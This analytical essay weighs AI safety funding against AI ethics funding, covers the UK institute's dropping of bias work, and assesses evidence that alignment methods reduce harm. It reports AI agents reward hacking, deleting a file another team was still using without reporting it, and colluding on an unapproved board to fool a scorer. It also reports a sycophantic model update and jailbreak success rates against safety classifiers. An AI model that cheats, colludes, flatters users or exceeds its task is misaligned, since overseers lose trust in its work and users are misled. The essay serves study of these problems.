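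No similar list exists for AI ethics. The largest recent pledge is Humanity AI. Ten American foundations promised it $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (October 2025). Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, less than the $160 million Coefficient Giving recently approved for one new alignment organization. Humanity AI's first open call, worth $10 million, is for community projects in education, labor and the arts (Humanity AI, 2026), so some of the money will go to subjects far from biased software.

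On these figures, safety funders will give about 18 times as much this year as Humanity AI will. The true gap is smaller, because universities and government agencies also pay for research on present harms, and some of the money on Manifund's list goes to it too. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, counts AI's effect on young people as part of its work on resilience.

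But a gap between two budgets is not displacement. Cancer research gets far more money than research on snakebite, and nobody concludes that oncologists took it from the snakebite clinics. To show displacement, critics would have to show that present harms would have received more if donors had never heard of extinction. One way is to compare foundations that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that didn't. Suppose both kinds gave $10 million a year to AI ethics before 2023. By 2026 those that ignored catastrophe give $15 million and those that took it up give $12 million. Displacement, in millions of dollars, is then

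(15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3

even though ethics budgets rose everywhere. With no displacement the answer would be about zero. A negative answer would mean that interest in catastrophe had brought in money for present harms.

Nobody seems to have done this calculation, and it would be hard to do, because the donors hardly overlap. None of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI is on Manifund's list, which is some evidence against displacement. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose other large causes include global health and farm animals. If they had never worried about AI, the billion dollars would more likely have gone to malaria nets than to audits of hiring software. Coefficient Giving says it is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals this year.

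At least one foundation that funds AI ethics gave more after warnings of human extinction filled the news in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the headlines, and one grantee doesn't show how funding for AI ethics changed overall.

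Growth on both sides doesn't rule out displacement either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument step by step and proposes that ChatGPT caused both the boom in investment and the worry about extinction. ChatGPT could also have raised budgets for AI ethics, which might have grown even faster without competition from work on extinction risk. Testing for displacement therefore requires comparing funding across foundations as well as across years.

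### Researchers

AI safety more plausibly draws people than money away from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving writes that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries "to compete for top talent." A university lab that studies discrimination needs some of the same programmers. If a safety organization offers one of them twice the pay, the lab can lose her even if its donors give as much as before.

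How often AI safety draws researchers away from work on present harms depends on where its new researchers come from. Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to help the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Few of them would otherwise have studied welfare algorithms. The share of conference papers on ethics also held steady while safety grew, which suggests that most newcomers came from elsewhere in computer science. But ethics might have grown without the competition. Surveying new safety researchers about what they had turned down would give a much better answer.

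### The British institute that dropped bias

Governments have less attention to spare than the public does. In November 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the organizers said other forums could deal better with bias and job losses. Wang (2024) reports in *Contesting AI Safety* that Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, challenged this focus at the summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

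When the British government launched the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, it said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to losing control of AI. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech." The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

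The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in that announcement that the institute's work "won't change." Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team's priorities had always been. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the government said when it launched the institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, made the same complaint in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, noting that the government had promised to tackle such harms through the AI institute.

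In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would handle bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination. The government therefore still planned to address bias. But paying for remedies is different from testing a powerful new model for bias, and the institute has the scientists and the relationships with AI companies that such tests require.

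Kyle explained in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff are scientists, not politicians, and do not decide what counts as bias. The distinction is weaker than it sounds, because a scientist can measure whether a model scores the same job application lower when the name on it changes, and leave someone else to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

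This is the clearest example of a government narrowing "safety" at the expense of a present harm, but it is a poor example of concern about extinction crowding out concern about discrimination. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too, and they gained a new team. Kyle's letter mentions models that escape human direction only near the end, as a future risk. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) blamed a turn toward defense and national security, which fits the announcement better. American politics may also have mattered, since American conservatives often describe efforts against bias as censorship, and the announcement ruled out bias and freedom of speech together. *A genealogy of AI safety* notes that the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025.

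Defenders of the displacement claim could still say that the summit made it easier for officials to cut bias from the institute's work in a single sentence, because they had already put catastrophe at the center and sent bias to other forums. That is plausible, but worry about catastrophe did not have this effect everywhere. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, covered civil rights and job losses as well as biological weapons, as Wang describes. The same fears were in the news in both countries, so the difference probably had more to do with what each government wanted.

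### Proposals that reject the choice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a single field that would rank every project by the harm it prevents. People would then argue about where the next dollar should go instead of about whole causes. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the greater danger might still give the next million to an audit of hiring software if the best safety projects already had all the money they could use. After this year's growth, that is a practical question for funders, though their answers will still depend on how likely they think extinction is.

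Other writers argue that present and catastrophic dangers are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) contends that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse, which would give even someone who cares only about extinction a reason to reduce that damage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the broader claim in its title. The claim often holds for laws, since a requirement to let in outside auditors helps them look for either kind of harm. It holds less well for the auditors' time, because an afternoon spent testing for bias can't also be spent testing for bioweapons risks.

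Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose putting much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. Because aligning one company's model does not protect against a different model that a criminal downloads, they want a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the attacker is a blackmailer, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent, and it can prepare without knowing which is most likely.

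Kapoor and colleagues criticize two opposing attitudes toward institutions. They think many AI executives, and even some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that a superintelligence would sweep aside every institution in its way. Others, they say, want to protect existing institutions from any change. In medicine, for example, one side expects AI to cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster.

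Resilience helps least in the case Hubinger fears most, because backup procedures are little use against a machine that can outthink everyone maintaining them. If such a machine arrives within a year or two, institutions may not have time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the idea that AI will soon automate AI research, but point to their own tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, so they may find out fairly soon whether they are right about how much time institutions have.

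They also call resilience the most neglected part of the portfolio, in an essay that announces a new organization to work on it. It may be less neglected now. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants cover defenses against biological and computer attacks, and in June it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in these grants. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

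## Which harms has alignment research reduced?

Defenders of alignment research have a good case that it has already protected people, which would make its funding easier to justify. A language model fresh from pretraining simply continues whatever text someone types. Alignment researchers found ways to make it answer questions, refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, and tell a suicidal user where to find help. People can do or check this work without having any opinion about the end of the world. Harding and Kirk-Giannini class this kind of training as research on preventing harm from current systems, along with removing hateful text from training data.

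Alignment research reduces harm only if a method changes how a model behaves, the change lasts once the public is using the model, and people suffer less as a result. A method can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. For example, a child-resistant cap may keep toddlers out of a pill bottle in a test, but parents may leave it loose at home, and even a tight cap doesn't prevent poisoning if the child finds another bottle.

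### How preference training works

InstructGPT is the best-documented early example of alignment research in a product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page.

They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Writing ideal answers is slow, and people can usually recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. So the contractors next ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. From these rankings, which covered about 33,000 requests, the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to give any answer a score. In the usual version of this method, the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, predict which one a person will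 prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discouraged large departures from the original model, which might otherwise have learned to produce strange answers that scored well without being good.

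Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 to GPT-3's own. On tasks such as summarizing a document, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

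This is strong evidence that the method changed the model's behavior. Ren and colleagues object that many safety scores rise simply because models get more capable, but that doesn't explain this result, since the small InstructGPT beat a far larger model. The result is also some evidence about real use, because the test requests came from OpenAI's customers. But nobody measured whether people came to less harm. An invented fact in a summary hurts people only if someone relies on it, and the contractors couldn't see what customers would do with the answers.

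### The update that flattered its users

Companies still train models on human preferences, but they now combine several kinds of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

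The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes together caused this by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A slight preference for flattery among users can become a strong habit in the model. If users choose the flattering answer over the honest one in 55 of 100 comparisons, flattery scores about 0.2 points higher by the formula above. Training keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely until a penalty or another reward counteracts it, so it doesn't reproduce the users' 55–45 split.

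The update did well in OpenAI's tests before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for flattery, and none of the launch tests measured it. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the process for approving a release.

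OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT‑4o update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many people. Withdrawing the update protected users from more bad advice, but alignment research deserves little credit because the main remedy was restoring the old model. An alignment method had also helped cause the sycophancy. The research became more useful afterwards, when OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

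### Users in distress

OpenAI's work on users in distress provides better evidence, because the company measured responses in real conversations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. A week later, OpenAI said it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).

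OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising the company. OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

| Subject of conversation | Fall in faulty responses in public use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Score on difficult test conversations, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
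|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings show the smallest improvement and are probably the most trustworthy, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. An automated grader produced the test scores using OpenAI's written descriptions of good and bad responses. OpenAI also used these descriptions to train the model, so some of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from the model learning the grader's rules. The scores also don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

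The problem with the figures for public use is instead that false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would add about 1,000 false alarms to those 500. The company acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change.

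Even so, this is evidence that an improvement persisted in a product, and it affected many people. About 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people at 500 million weekly users. Critics who say that alignment methods do nothing for people whom AI already harms have to account for this case. They could fairly reply that OpenAI acted after a lawsuit, and that some of the protection came from measures other than alignment research, such as expanded access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take a break.

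OpenAI didn't measure whether the users were any better off. A response can follow every guideline and still leave someone just as desperate. A user who gets a hotline number might call it, or might switch to a less careful chatbot.

### Blocking dangerous requests

Companies also use classifiers to filter out dangerous requests and answers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported training classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. When it tried 10,000 artificial attacks on a model, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

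Because Anthropic changed only the classifiers, it could attribute the difference to them. Measurements of finished products can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of other protections, but they cover what the public can use. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

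An attacker can try again, of course. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 24 attempts would give him slightly better than even odds against GPT-6.2 Astra:

1 − (1 − 0.029)^24 ≈ 0.51

An attacker would need only 11 attempts against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from his failures and the company may close his account. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

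Most people who try to get around AI models' safeguards fail. Gray Swan pays prizes to those who succeed, and its competition in late November 2026 drew 4,508 participants. They made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, and only about a quarter of the participants succeeded even once. The safeguards are evidently an obstacle, but they don't reliably stop the most skilled attackers.

It is much harder to show that these safeguards have prevented an attack. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can download another model that has no filter, and dangerous instructions may be useless to someone without a laboratory. Biological attacks are also so rare that a year without one would prove very little. The best available evidence would be indirect, such as experiments comparing how far novices get with a protected model, an unprotected one and a search engine.

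### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it properly. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach a goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one test Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

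The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance can't explain a gap this large, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These results are good evidence that misalignment isn't only a matter of faith. The agents did things that the people who set the tasks wouldn't have wanted, and Gray Swan could count how often. The results also show that capable models don't inevitably cheat often, since some of the most capable cheat least.

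But they don't show that alignment research caused the difference. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training. OpenAI might have trained its model on tasks with fewer loopholes, giving it fewer chances to learn to cheat. It might have trained on tests that resemble Gray Swan's, or the model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the score doesn't simply reflect how much a company cares about alignment. The ranking also depends on what is tested, and Google's newest models are among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

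Gray Swan has conflicts of interest. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It publishes detailed results but keeps the test questions secret so that companies can't train on them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly.

Results from the British government's AI Security Institute suggest caution about the low scores. The institute counts an agent as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the limits of its task. Every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor for cheating may miss some cases. It tested older models on different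 work, so we can't tell whether OpenAI has since improved its models or Gray Swan's scenarios are less likely to prompt misbehavior.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether changing only the instructions reduces cheating. Each of 22 models attempted the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%.

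That is good evidence of cause and effect, though only in a test. In the cheating that remained, models searched the web less and probed the testing system more. Kouremetis reports that the warnings made four models cheat more. This may be partly chance, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, and one or two extra cheats could produce an apparent increase.

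An agent that behaves well alone may also misbehave in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On new problems, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

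Companies now use agents in large groups. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer. A low score for a single agent would have been poor evidence of how that group would behave.

It would be even weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Ouyang and colleagues admit that improving current models doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but they argue that it lets researchers find out what works. The two kinds of problem may be connected, since Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Jurkovic and colleagues judged in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low as of July, but they gave alignment training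 little credit for that. OpenAI, whose model came first in Gray Swan's test, said in September that the industry hadn't "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026)).

### What the methods cost

Preference training teaches a model the quirks of the people who judge it. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed several possibilities and replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told the contractors to reward modesty. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers say they aligned the model with this group's preferences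 and their own, not with human values in general. This supports Gebru and Torres's worry about whose values the systems follow.

Making a model more obedient can also do harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3. OpenAI had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones, but had not yet trained it to refuse.

Toxicity filters can harm the people they are meant to protect. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of abusive posts were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. People who labeled the posts had often mistaken the dialect for rudeness, and the classifiers learned the mistake. Using such a classifier to clean training data removes some harmless writing by Black people along with the abuse. Ouyang and colleagues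 cite later research which found that making models less toxic can make them worse at handling the language of under-represented groups.

Those classifiers are old, and the size of the error may have changed. But such an error could matter a great deal in a conversation about suicide, where a chatbot might miss a warning or mistake an ordinary expression for a threat. OpenAI's October figures are totals for all users, so a failure like this might not be visible in them. The company could check by having clinicians who know the dialect rate a separate set of conversations.

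### Does it matter that alignment sells?

People will pay more for a chatbot that follows instructions than for one that rambles. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training made GPT-3 more helpful than making it 100 times larger would have. The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Later in 2022, OpenAI used the same approach to build ChatGPT, which started the AI boom.

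A critic could say that this was product development under a nobler name. There is also a more serious objection. If a method makes each conversation less harmful but attracts many more users, the total harm may rise. Suppose harm per conversation falls by 80% while the number of conversations grows tenfold:

0.2 × 10 = 2

The total harm has doubled. The benefits have grown too, and some of the new users would otherwise have used a worse product, so this doesn't show that the world is worse off. But a lower rate of bad answers isn't enough to show that a method has reduced harm. People who believe that the race to superintelligence may kill everyone have an even stronger reason to regret ChatGPT's success.

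Ouyang and colleagues answer part of this objection with the idea of an "alignment tax", meaning whatever a developer gives up to make a model behave well. They argue that companies may not adopt a method with a high tax, so a low tax is good news. This seems right. A method can help sell a product and still make it safer, as good brakes do for cars.

Preference training helps sell products, which doesn't count against the methods but does make spending on them poor evidence that a company cares about safety. A company that cared only about revenue would do the same. Cases where safety and sales conflict are more revealing. OpenAI withdrew an update that its test users had liked, and it now trains ChatGPT to encourage people who depend on it to spend time with other people. Both decisions could reduce use, though both also followed bad publicity. We should expect companies to underinvest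 in such protections unless a law or a lawsuit makes neglect expensive.

### Evidence about people

In each of these cases, the evidence stops before it reaches the people whom the research is supposed to help.

| Example | How far the evidence reaches | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Better answers to customers' requests in tests | That fewer people acted on false information |
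| Withdrawing the flattering update | The behavior stopped in public use | Whether the update had harmed anyone, and how badly |
| Responses to distress | Fewer faulty responses in public use, by OpenAI's own measure | That fewer users hurt themselves |
| Classifiers | Fewer successful attacks in tests | That would-be attackers gave up or failed |
| Warnings against cheating | Less cheating in tests | That agents did less damage to customers' work |

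User complaints can't show which harms alignment research has reduced. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or couldn't be undone. Nobody has verified the complaints. They come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers are more likely to post than, say, people who have lost a benefits claim. We also don't know how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so more complaints might only mean more use. The collection does suggest that tests should cover more than cheating, since only 6% of the complaints concern reward hacking, while 43% concern agents that did more than anyone had asked.

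The companies have far better records, but outsiders can rarely study them, as Strauss and colleagues complain. OpenAI already runs a suitable kind of experiment when it gives an updated model to a small share of users before release and compares them with the rest. It looks mostly at what people use and like, but it could also ask volunteers about their well-being some weeks later or, with their permission, consult their health records.

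Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose that in an average month 20 in every 100,000 users suffer some serious harm, and that a new model prevents a fifth of it. Among a million people using the old model, about 200 would be harmed, compared with 160 among a million using the new one. The difference of 40 is about twice the variation that chance would typically produce:

√(200 + 160) ≈ 19

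The effect would therefore be barely detectable. A university with a thousand volunteers could not detect it, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could within a month. If OpenAI already knew the new model was safer, it would be hard to justify making half of its users wait for it. But in April 2025 OpenAI thought an update was an improvement, and found out otherwise only after releasing it to everyone.
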